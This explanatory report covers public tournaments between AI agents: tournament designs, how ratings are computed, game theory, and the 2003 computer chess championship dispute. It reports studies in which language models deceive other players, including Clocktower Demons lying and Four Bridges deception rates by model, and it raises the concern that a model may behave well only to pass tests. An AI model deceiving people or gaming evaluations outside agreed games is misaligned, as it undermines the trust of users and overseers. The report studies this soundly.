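# Public Tournaments Between AI Agents as Evidence of Strategic Behavior

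## What these tournaments are and what counts as strategic behavior

A tournament between AI agents is a series of games in which programs or language models play one another under common rules and an organizer publishes the results. In November 2026, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a party game of hidden roles. All the players were language models, general AI systems that read and write text. Copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. Only the evil players knew who their teammates were. Each day the players argued and then voted to execute someone, and each night the Demon, who led the evil team, secretly killed a player. To win, the good team had to execute the Demon before the evil team killed them off.

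Programs have played each other in organized contests since 1970, first in chess and later in poker, bargaining and games that involve alliances. Many people now read the results as evidence of how AI systems treat one another, particularly whether they lie and whether they keep agreements. The strength of that evidence depends largely on who devised the observed play and whether the player could have done well by behaving differently.

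In this report, behavior is strategic when it depends on what other players are likely to do. Moving a pawn to prevent an attack in chess is strategic, and so is lying about one's role in Clocktower. Game theory studies such behavior, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

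### Whose strategy is on show

In a program contest, the entrant, meaning the person or team that submits the agent, settles the program's strategy before play begins. Examples include the computer chess championships and the tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to send in strategies for a game called the prisoner's dilemma. If a program retaliates after an opponent acts against it, someone decided that it should, and a reader can usually find the line of code responsible. Programs that learn are partly an exception. A poker program may have learned how to bet over billions of practice hands, and its author could not predict a particular bet, but the author still chose the goal and the method of learning.

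In a prompt contest, people submit written instructions for a language model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 participants from more than fifty countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Since the model never changed, differences between the agents come from the entrants' instructions and from chance. The organizers chose this model because, in pilot tests, it followed prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried, which reduces the influence of its own habits. The habits that remain are common to all the agents, so they cannot be seen in a ranking of prompts, and the same prompts might well finish in a different order on another model.

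In a model arena, the organizer enters language models as their developers supply them, rather than strategies submitted by contestants. Each model plays through a harness, the software and prompts that show it the state of play and turn its text into moves. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced one such arena, Kaggle Game Arena, in August 2025, with open-source harnesses so that outsiders could inspect them. In another, *AI Diplomacy*, the media company Every had language models play the seven powers in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, to find out whether systems designed as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing. Patel's Clocktower games are also model arenas.

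The strategy in a model arena is closer to being the model's own, but whoever writes the harness still influences it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that 58.9% of the orders from a small model, Mistral-Small, told units to hold their position. They rewrote the prompt three times, and in the final version they told the model that holding had a 0% win rate and compared its units to conquistadors. The share of hold orders fell to 24.1%. With the same final prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, went from winning 3 games in 10 to winning 9 in 10. Someone who saw only the later games might have concluded that these models were aggressive by nature. For their main comparison of models, Duffy and colleagues went back to plain prompts to avoid steering play.

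The software around the model, called its harness, matters as well as the wording. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games and scored each participant by the share of opponents it finished ahead of. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.2% in one harness and 58.3% in another. In The Castles of Burgundy, it scored 79.2% in the first harness and 37.5% in the second, while in Ark Nova it scored 37.5% and 70.8%. These single-game figures are rough because each participant played each game only twelve times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged almost exactly the same in its two harnesses. Still, Zhang and colleagues seem right to list every participant as a model together with its harness.

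Some events mix the designs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote strategies in ordinary prose, which were then converted into Python programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. The models devised these strategies before play began, but the researchers had told each model to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a variant in which models write programs that can read the opponent's source code. According to IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*, researchers could enter their own models in a contest of four text games at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, so both the models and the people who entered them shaped the play.

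The timeline below places the main events by design. Werewolf, which appears in it, is a simpler relative of Clocktower.

| Date | Event | What the entrant or organizer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | First United States computer chess championship, New York | Programs |
| 1974 | First World Computer Chess Championship, Stockholm | Programs |
| 1980 | Axelrod publishes his prisoner's dilemma tournaments | Programs |
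| 2006 | Annual Computer Poker Competition begins | Programs |
| 2010 | Automated Negotiating Agents Competition begins | Programs |
| March 2025 | Vaccaro and colleagues report on their negotiation contest | Prompts for one model |
| 2025 | Every stages AI Diplomacy | Models in a harness |
| August 2025 | Kaggle Game Arena opens with chess | Models in a harness |
| December 2025 | Theory-of-mind challenge at NeurIPS | Entrants' own models |
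| February 2026 | Game Arena adds Werewolf and poker | Models in a harness |
| October 2026 | Zhang and colleagues report on ten board games | Models in several harnesses |
| November 2026 | Patel reports on Blood on the Clocktower | Models in a harness |

### Two kinds of game

The choice of game limits what anyone can observe, however the tournament is designed. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are both zero-sum. In a simpler example, one player hides a coin in the left or right hand, the other guesses which hand holds it, and the loser pays the winner 1 unit.

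| | Guess left | Guess right |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin in left hand** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Coin in right hand** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players have some interests in common and some in conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, which *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reuses for games between language models and classical programs. Player A's payoff comes first.

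| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 5 instead of 3. If only one player defects, the other can gain by defecting too, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. It leaves both players with 1 when both could have had 3. The payoffs also satisfy a second condition, that 5 + 0 is less than 3 + 3, so over many rounds two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Repetition adds more equilibria, including cooperative ones, which is why Axelrod used long series of rounds.

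No cell of the coin game is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. In equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose the hider uses the left hand with probability *p*. A guesser who always says "left" wins 2*p* − 1 per round on average, and one who always says "right" wins 1 − 2*p*. One of these averages is positive unless *p* is one half, so the hider is safe only when choosing each hand with equal probability. The same is true of the guesser.

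A two-player zero-sum game can therefore show concealment and calculation but not cooperation, because the players have no shared interests. Chess results, for example, don't show whether an agent would keep a bargain. In Clocktower and Werewolf, the teams have opposing interests, but teammates win or lose together.

### Deception, bluff, cooperation and collusion

Deception means causing another player to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. A program's move counts as deceptive if the program benefits because the other player is misled, whether or not the program has a mind with intentions.

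According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a person can deceive without saying anything false, through misleading truths, actions that convey a false impression, or silence that leads others to a false conclusion. In one of Patel's games, the Demon posed as a good player with the power to detect evil ones and truthfully accused a member of its own evil team, who had proposed the plan. The village executed the teammate, another player's power later confirmed the accusation, and the Demon became the most trusted player.

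Silence is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as disputed whether deception must aim at a false belief or may only keep someone from a true one, and the answer can change a result a great deal. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four language models choose among four rooms. One room deducted points, and only one player knew which. The study counted that player as deceptive if it neither shared what it knew nor used it to help the others. SpaceXAI's model Grok 4.6 met that broad standard in all 49 of its runs. But 69% of its runs fell in a category for staying silent or going along with a plan that sent someone else into the bad room. A definition that requires aiming at a false belief would exclude at least some of those runs.

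Mistakes can look like deception. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy trials, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A model that promises support and then writes an invalid order by mistake has broken its promise without deceiving anyone.

A bluff is a move within the rules that represents a stronger position than the player holds. When a poker player bets heavily on a weak hand and the opponent folds because they believe the hand is strong, the bet meets the definition of deception, but the rules allow it, and both players accepted that bets might mislead when they sat down. A strong opponent may also fold without holding a false belief, knowing exactly how often such bets are bluffs but not whether this one is. Either way, a bluff is poor evidence that the same agent would mislead someone who had not agreed to play.

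Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit while giving something up or taking a risk. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a cooperator risks ending up with 0. Collusion is coordination between nominal rivals that benefits them and harms others, such as opponents, customers or the contest itself. Two werewolves who plan their votes together are cooperating rather than colluding, because the rules made them teammates. If a villager secretly helped the werewolves because the same model was playing on both sides, that would be collusion, and it would hurt the other villagers' chances of winning.

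Cooperation and collusion can be the same act. When rival sellers agree to keep prices high, each gives up the chance to undercut the other, so they are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The extra profit comes from their customers, who are not in the payoff table. So a finding that agents "learned to cooperate" in a market game may be good or bad news, depending on whom the payoffs leave out. An alliance of two Diplomacy players against a third also fits the definition of collusion, though such alliances are an expected part of the game, as bluffing is in poker.

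### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's capability is what it can do when the situation calls for it, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a real choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two with different formulas. For a capability, the probability of success at a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's level, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success rises near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability therefore never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so success is most likely when the propensity is between the limits. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30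 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A timid agent takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the second option, which has the highest average value.

Frequent lying is to be expected in a game that rewards it. In Clocktower, players are assigned their roles, and an evil player who answers every question truthfully will lose. A win by an evil player therefore shows that the model can sustain a lie when its role requires one. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, similarly presents Werewolf as a way to probe models' capabilities for deception without real-world stakes. A loss is harder to interpret because the score is the same whether the model was unable to lie well or reluctant to lie at all.

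*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent of its own. It also reports that larger, newer models found most of the scenarios in one widely used honesty test unconvincing. A model that recognizes that it is in a game may likewise only be playing a role.

A test of propensity has to make honesty a viable choice. *Four Bridges* does this better than Clocktower. It assigns no deceptive roles, and the informed player, who knows which room is bad, can reach the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and arranging to take a good room alone. Casey and colleagues classed 73% of runs across eight models as deceptive, with individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. Such a wide range in the same game is hard to explain unless the models differ in their tendency to deceive. However,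 the prompt told every player to maximize its score and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret. Casey and colleagues also acknowledge that models may weigh the consequences of deceit less in a game than in real use. The tendency varied with circumstances too, as GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its runs but in none when all the players learned that one of them knew the bad room.

A propensity is a tendency in a given kind of situation, and measuring it requires observing a model in many kinds of situations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) named this as a main difficulty in testing whether a model behaves well. Evaluators need assurance across a wide range of settings, and they need to rule out that the model is behaving well only to pass the test. A tournament usually repeats a single setting hundreds of times, which is much better suited to measuring skill than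 propensity.

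## How match results become rankings, and what a ranking can prove

A tournament produces hundreds or thousands of results, which the organizer usually condenses into a table with one number for each agent. In chess, and in many of the arenas where language models play, that number is an Elo rating. The ratings are closer to a prediction than to a record of who is better, and they are reliable only if the agents played enough games and their strengths fall into a single order.

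### From scores to ratings

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the expected score is one half. For a gap of 430 points, the exponent is −430/400 = −1.075, and 10^(−1.075) is about 0.084, so *E* is 1/1.084, or about 0.92. The stronger player should score about 92 points in 100 games, which could come from 92 wins and 8 losses or from 84 wins and 16 draws. The University at Buffalo lecture *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) therefore prefers the term "points expectation" to "win probability".

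The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *Game Arena*, the technical report on Kaggle's platform (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), set the weakest chess model's rating to 0, which put the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 1325. This does not mean that the model plays as well as a person with a chess federation rating of 1325.

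The formula also assumes that A's results against B and B's results against C are enough to predict how A would do against C, even if A and C have never played. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A is 800 above C, and the predicted odds are 100 to 1.

An organizer can update Elo ratings after each game. The new rating is the old one plus *K* times the difference between the actual and the expected score, where the organizer chooses *K*. With *K* at 20, a favorite who is 430 points ahead gains 1.6 points by winning and loses 18.4 by losing. This suits people, whose strength changes over the years. A language model stays the same between games unless someone retrains it, so arenas often fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at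 *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). With *s* = 10^(*R*/400), where *R* is the rating, this is the same formula Elo uses for the expected score. A computer then searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. With those ratings, each agent's expected total score equals its actual total.

Halving the error margin on the rating gap between two agents takes four times as many games. If two evenly matched agents play *n* games without draws, the 95% margin is roughly ±680/√*n* Elo points, or about 108 points after 40 games, 68 after 100 and 22 after 1,000. Draws and games against other opponents narrow it somewhat.

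Each pair of models in Kaggle's chess table played 40 games, 20 with each color. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297, each with a margin of error of about 100 points. The 28-point gap gives Pro an expected score of 54% against Flash, and it would take roughly 600 games between them to distinguish that from an even match. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeated the contest from twenty popular openings, Flash led Pro by 1263 to 1253. OpenAI's o3 was third both times. In the first table it was 288 points behind Flash, giving Flash an expected score of 84% against it. The results therefore show that both Gemini models were stronger than o3 at this task, but not which of the two was better.

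These margins cover only chance variation in the games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the recorded games, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratings for each sample. Every sample comes from the same harness and prompt. More games in one harness would not have revealed the differences between harnesses that Zhang and colleagues found in their board games.

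### Knockout and all-play-all

Tournaments staged for viewers are often knockouts, in which the loser of each match is eliminated. Kelly announced one for February 2026 between the top eight models on Game Arena's poker leaderboard, to be livestreamed over three days. Research rankings normally come from a round-robin, in which every agent plays every other. Suppose one of eight agents wins 60% of its games against each rival, and the other seven are evenly matched. This edge is realistic, since the strongest model in Game Arena's poker results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent.

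If the best of the eight agents wins each game with probability 0.6 and each round is a single game, it wins the knockout with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. In a best-of-three match, it can win 2–0, with probability 0.36, or 2–1, with probability 0.288, for a total of 0.648. Its chance of winning three such matches in a row is about 27%, so it still fails to take the title almost three times in four.

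In an all-play-all with 100 games per pairing, the same agent plays 700 games and should win about 420. Each rival should win about 40 games against it and 300 against the others, for a total of 340. The lead of 80 wins is about four times the typical swing from luck, which is close to 20 wins.

| Format | Most games the best agent can play | Chance that it finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, single games | 3 | 22% |
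| Knockout, best of three | 9 | 27% |
| Knockout, best of five | 15 | 32% |
| Knockout, 100-game matches | 300 | 94% |
| All-play-all, 100 games per pairing | 700 | over 99.9% |

The row for 100-game matches, which assumes a coin toss after a tie, shows that short matches cause most of the trouble, rather than the bracket. But the bracket also has a flaw that longer matches do not remove. With a random draw, the two best agents land in the same half three times in seven, and so cannot both reach the final. The losing finalist may be the second-best agent or merely one with an easier path. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore treat brackets as a form of public communication and base all their analyses on the all-play-all games.

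### Strengths that run in a circle

Ratings can't predict results accurately, whatever the schedule, if the agents have no single order of strength. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each wins every game against one rival and loses every game against the other, so all three score 50% and receive the same rating. Equal ratings imply an even contest in every pairing, but in each pairing one side wins every game. Playing more games would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the ratings without correcting these predictions.

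Now a second copy of the scissors program enters. The two copies tie with each other, and nobody else's play changes. Rock has two opponents it can beat, while paper has two that beat it. A Bradley-Terry fit gives these ratings, with scissors fixed at 0:

| Program | Score before | Rating before | Score after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0 | 67% | +92 |
| Scissors (each copy) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
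| Paper | 50% | 0 | 33% | −92 |

Under the new ratings, rock should score 74% against paper, but it loses every game. Adding a copy of rock instead would put paper on top, and adding a copy of paper would put scissors on top. Copies are harmless when the results fit the formula, because results against each new opponent match the existing rating gaps. They distort the table when an agent does much better against some opponents than its general strength would predict.

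In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which both players lose heavily if they make the same choice. They took agents that mixed the three moves in various proportions and rated each by its average result. Rock came first in an unbiased field, but scissors came first when the field was crowded with agents that mostly played paper. Fields of language models may also be crowded with similar agents, because developers release models in families and teams submit many versions of one agent. For instance, the 2025 NeurIPS contest of four text games drew 944 agents from 76 teams, about twelve per team.

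It is less clear how often language models form real circles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for them in 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models. They counted a win for one model over another when the first was on the winning team and the second was on the losing team. They then looked for chains in which each model had an advantage over the next and the last had an advantage over the first. They found none in the full data, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average. A small tournament can therefore produce a circle by chance, so a report that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs to be based on many games.

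Even when no group of agents beat each other in a circle, a single score may not predict the result of every pairing. In Game Arena's poker contest, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin in chips, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third in chips because it won very large amounts from the weak ones. It would have ranked lower if the contest had counted matches instead of chips.

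### Ratings from an equilibrium

One proposed fix is to stop giving every opponent equal weight. Suppose two people each enter one of three programs, rock, paper or scissors, in a match, and each wants to win. In the Nash equilibrium, each person picks each program a third of the time. A program's rating is its average result against an opponent chosen in those proportions, so all three programs have the same rating. If a copy of scissors is added, it and the original share the third that scissors had, and no rating changes. Marris and colleagues call this property clone invariance and note that Elo lacks it.

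The method works well for two players with opposed interests. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* notes that some techniques do not apply to other kinds of game, and that a Nash equilibrium can be intractable to compute. A game may also have several equilibria that imply different ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving, where keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria and nothing in the game determines which one to use.

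Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard has a column headed "Equilibrium Rating", and the technical report explains the calculation. Werewolf needs a special rating because a model's raw win rate depends on both its skill and the role it happens to get. Players are villagers, werewolves, a Seer who can learn one player's role each night, or a Doctor who can protect someone. The calculation starts with each model's win rate in each role, then sets up an imaginary three-player game.

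1. One player picks a role, and the two others each pick a model.
2. The first model-picker receives the difference between the two models' win rates in that role, and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
3. The role-picker receives the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead.

If model A wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 50%, the role-picker scores 0.10 for choosing the werewolf role. If both win 55% as the Doctor, the role-picker scores zero for choosing that role. The role-picker therefore favors roles in which the models' win rates differ, and the model-pickers favor models that do well in those roles.

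The next step is to solve this game for a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends a choice to each player and no player can gain by departing from it, as with drivers at a traffic light. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose the correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. They avoided a Nash equilibrium because it might put all its weight on one role and so magnify the noise in that role's results. To adjust for uncertainty, they replaced each difference in win rates with the probability that one model's rate is really higher, which moves toward one half when the data are noisy. A model's rating is its average result against the pairs of opponent and role that the equilibrium selects.

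Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest equilibrium rating, at 0.10%, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest, at −6.78%, where zero means breaking even. Elo and two methods from voting theory ranked the eight models in the same order, but the equilibrium ratings separated close rivals more clearly. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 had Elo ratings of 124 and 122 with nearly identical margins of error, while the margins on their equilibrium ratings overlapped only slightly.

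Duplicate entries may well distort this rating. Kaggle's method builds on work by Liu and colleagues, who warn that maximum entropy in its usual form is sensitive to copies. The most even split between two options gives each a half, but if one option is listed three times under different names, the other gets only a quarter. Liu and colleagues devised a different measure of entropy that treats near-identical options as one. Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by basing ratings on how much a player would lose by departing from the most stable equilibrium.

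Liu and colleagues tested their version on 17 language models that answered 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 additions, it had fallen well below first in the Elo ranking, but it was still first under their equilibrium ratings after 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the equilibrium rankings shifted too. The experiment is good evidence about how stable the methods are, but it is poor evidence about which model was best because the judge was also a contestant.

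Clone-invariant ratings can fail to produce a single winner. When Marris and colleagues applied theirs to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models from four developers tied for first place, each with a different strength. That result may well be accurate, but a four-way tie makes a leaderboard less useful for choosing a model and less exciting to watch.

### Invalid moves and timeouts

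All these methods start from a list of wins, draws and losses, but an agent can lose without being outplayed. It may run out of time, name a dead player as its target or write its move in a format the software rejects. Suppose two agents are equally good whenever a game runs to its end, but one of them loses 40% of their games through such errors. The other scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which gives it a lead of 147 Elo points even though its strategy is no better.

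*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates two sources of an AI model's success, reliability and proficiency. Its data come from TextArena, a platform for games played in text, and cover 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches, some with human players. To measure reliability, one part of the statistical model estimates the chance that a match ends early because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves. To measure proficiency, the other part estimates the chance of a win, draw or loss in matches that do not end that way. Both parts describe the AI models and the games in terms of the same small set of underlying skills. Only proficiency is relevant to a claim that one model reasons better about its opponents.

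TextArena's public leaderboard does not make this division. It uses TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for Xbox Live. As TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* explains, the system represents each player's skill as a bell curve with an average and an uncertainty that shrinks as the player completes more games. *TextArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the platform, prefers TrueSkill to Elo because it can rate teams as well as individuals and reached reliable estimates faster in the platform's tests. But a win caused by an opponent's formatting error raises a player's average just as a clever win does.

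The NeurIPS contest, which ran on TextArena's software, shows how large the effect can be. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report by the contest's organizers and participants, counts the final-stage games in which at least one player made an error.

| Game | Final-stage games with an error | What followed an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The software entered "cooperate" instead |
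| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ended |
| Codenames (giving one-word clues to a partner) | 38.6% | The game ended at once |
| Secret Mafia (a version of Werewolf) | 50.3% | A correction or one retry; a repeated error could be fatal |

In the division for small models, the highest-ranked Secret Mafia agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 ended with an opponent's forfeit. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal eight to twelve, so the players had hardly begun to deceive or detect anyone. As a rule of thumb, the report proposes that if more than about 30% of games contain an error, and those that break off typically do so before half the expected length, a high rank mainly reflects outlasting agents that made mistakes.

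The clean record in the prisoner's dilemma may also be misleading, because the software turned invalid answers into cooperation. Anyone who counts cooperative moves may be counting formatting failures as deliberate cooperation. The released logs keep the original text, so readers can verify which moves were invalid answers. Game Arena's poker software similarly checked or folded for a model after its second illegal action in a row, which could look like timid play.

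Errors arguably belong in the score, because someone who wants to use an agent cares whether it can follow the rules, and an agent that loses track of the board has failed at part of the game. In Game Arena's chess contest, the weakest models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, regularly needed more than five retries per game after illegal moves, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. The weakest models' low ratings are fair measures of how well they play chess, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about planning against an opponent unless illegal moves are reported separately from poor strategy.

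### Conduct behind the score

A well-made rating supports only the claim that one configuration of an agent scores better than another at a particular game against a particular set of opponents. That advantage may not carry over to a different game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Game Arena's tables for chess and Werewolf but finished eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 was first.

The number also doesn't show how an agent won. In Secret Mafia, team Tungsten's agent earned a rating of 23.8, between two rivals rated 27.2 and 18.4. *MINDGAMES* compared the text of the agents' messages and found that the two rivals wrote similarly, while Tungsten's agent wrote quite differently. An agent that wins by quiet deduction can rank next to one that wins by bullying other players into a vote.

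Researchers can supplement rankings by counting particular acts, but the counts can be hard to interpret. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several such measures in Werewolf, including how often players in key roles survived and how accurately models voted. They set these measures aside because the models barely differed on them and because a good play can look like a bad one. For example, a team may gain by sacrificing its Seer, and a model that has privately identified a werewolf may vote with the crowd to avoid drawing attention.

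Before any rating begins, the scoring rule can give the same score to agents that behaved differently. In the prisoner's dilemma at NeurIPS, three agents played together, and each received +1 if it finished with the highest total, ties included, and −1 if it did not. Three agents that cooperated in every round would tie and receive +1 each, as would three agents that betrayed one another in every round.

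## Computer chess championships

A chess score is a better guide to a program's behavior than a prisoner's dilemma score, because a chess program can do little to its opponent except try to win. The people who enter and operate the programs have more options, and what two of them did at championships in 2003 and from 2006 to 2010 affected who held the world title.

### Who enters and who operates the machine

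The World Computer Chess Championship, organized by the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), a body of programmers and researchers, ran from 1974 to 2024. Amateurs, academics and companies could enter programs on any hardware, from a home computer to a supercomputer, but they had to attend in person. A human operator for each program entered the opponent's moves, played the program's replies on an ordinary chessboard and pressed the clock. Time limits varied. At a 2017 companion event, where every program ran on the same type of computer, each side had 45 minutes plus 7 seconds per move.

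Many strong programs did not enter, partly because of the travel and the strict rules on original authorship. Sixteen programs competed in 2003. *WCCC 2017*, a round-by-round report by Krabbenbos et al. (2017), shows that only four competed in 2017. The 2024 event, which the ICGA titled "The 50th Anniversary", was the last.

The leading event in 2026 is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition between chess-playing programs, or engines. The engines run on hardware provided by the organizers, and software passes the moves between them without human operators. The engines play in leagues. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* describes a 2020–21 season with 39 engines in six tiers, with promotion and relegation between them. The two best engines in the top league then meet in a 100-game Superfinal. In Season 21, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*,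 each engine had 120 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. The games start from deliberately unbalanced openings, and each engine plays both sides of every opening.

Stockfish, an open-source engine, won TCEC Season 29 in April 2026 by beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, and the season title was its twelfth in a row. A score of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. If the games were independent, the 95% margin would be about 8 percentage points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the win. The match measures chess strength more reliably than most contests between AI agents measure anything.

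### Why the programs have little to hide or share

In chess, both players see the whole position, and neither has hidden cards or a secret role. Secrecy therefore matters less than in the coin game described earlier, where a hider who announced which hand held the coin would lose every round. A perfect chess player could publish its planned reply to every possible move and lose nothing, because each reply would already be the best one available. Real engines are imperfect, so an opponent could still benefit from knowing their weaknesses.

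The usual way of choosing a move also makes tricks unlikely. A traditional engine looks ahead through sequences of moves and scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that turns features such as material and king safety into a number. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose White can either play a quiet move that leads to an even position or set a trap. The trap wins a queen, worth about nine pawns, if Black falls for it, but loses a pawn if Black replies correctly. An engine playing White values the trap at minus one pawn, the result of Black's best reply, so it plays the quiet move.

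An engine may still play a move that happens to work as a trap. But its opponent has all the information needed to detect the trap, so an engine that falls for it has miscalculated without having been given any false information. The engines also can't talk to each other, so they can't make threats or promises.

The players have no reason to cooperate within a single game, but in a tournament, two entrants can share an interest in a result that hurts a third. This can happen because a half point that doesn't matter to one entrant may decide the title for another. A chess engine calculates moves in the current game and normally has no information about the standings, although its operator does.

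### A draw that nobody claimed

In the last round of the eleventh World Computer Chess Championship in Graz, Austria, on November 29, 2003, Stefan Meyer-Kahlen's program Shredder, a former champion, played Jonny, an amateur program by a newcomer, Johannes Zwanzger. ChessBase's *Fritz and Shredder win Computer Chess Championship* (2003) reported that Shredder was displaying an advantage of more than ten pawns when it began checking Jonny's king back and forth with a rook. A bug had stopped Shredder from making progress. The same position occurred after Black's 33rd, 35th and 37th moves.

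Chess rules let a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time with the same side to move. Jonny rated the position as exactly even and displayed a message announcing the threefold repetition. Zwanzger did not claim the draw, and later said he did not want to draw with Meyer-Kahlen "just because his program has a bug". Instead, he made Jonny's move on the board. Shredder chose a different move this time and gave checkmate on move 51.

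The win left Shredder level with Fritz on 9.5 points out of 11, according to the final table in Game AI Forum's *11th World Computer Chess Championship*. A draw would have left Shredder on 9 points and given Fritz the title outright. The two programs met in a rapid playoff the next day. ChessBase's *Shredder wins the Computer World Championship* (2003) reports that they drew the first game and Shredder won the second to become world champion.

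The ICGA let the win stand. Its president, David Levy, explained in a statement dated the same day that a player must claim the draw before making the move on the board. He wrote that the message on Jonny's screen was information and did not count as a claim. The operator called the tournament director, Jaap van den Herik, too late, after completing the move and pressing the clock.

Amir Ban, who programmed the third-placed Deep Junior, gave a different account, which ChessBase printed alongside the ruling. According to Ban, Zwanzger first went to van den Herik and asked permission to continue the game. Van den Herik did not hear or understand the request and told him to wait. When van den Herik reached the board, the move was already there, and he assumed Zwanzger was trying to claim a draw. Zwanzger corrected the misunderstanding in front of the other programmers after the game, but van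 den Herik replied that an operator's intentions did not change the sequence of events.

Ban objected that a human player may decline a draw out of chivalry, but an operator has no right to act against the program's interests. He compared it to resigning on behalf of a program whose opponent had just blundered away its last pawn. ChessBase, which sells Fritz, also argued that operators were supposed to be completely passive. It doubted the ICGA's reading of the screen message, because chess programs had always announced repetitions this way and never notified an arbiter themselves. Because the event was supposed to compare programs and Jonny had found the draw, Ban and ChessBase seem to have had the better argument about the purpose of the contest, even if the ICGA was right about the wording of the rules.

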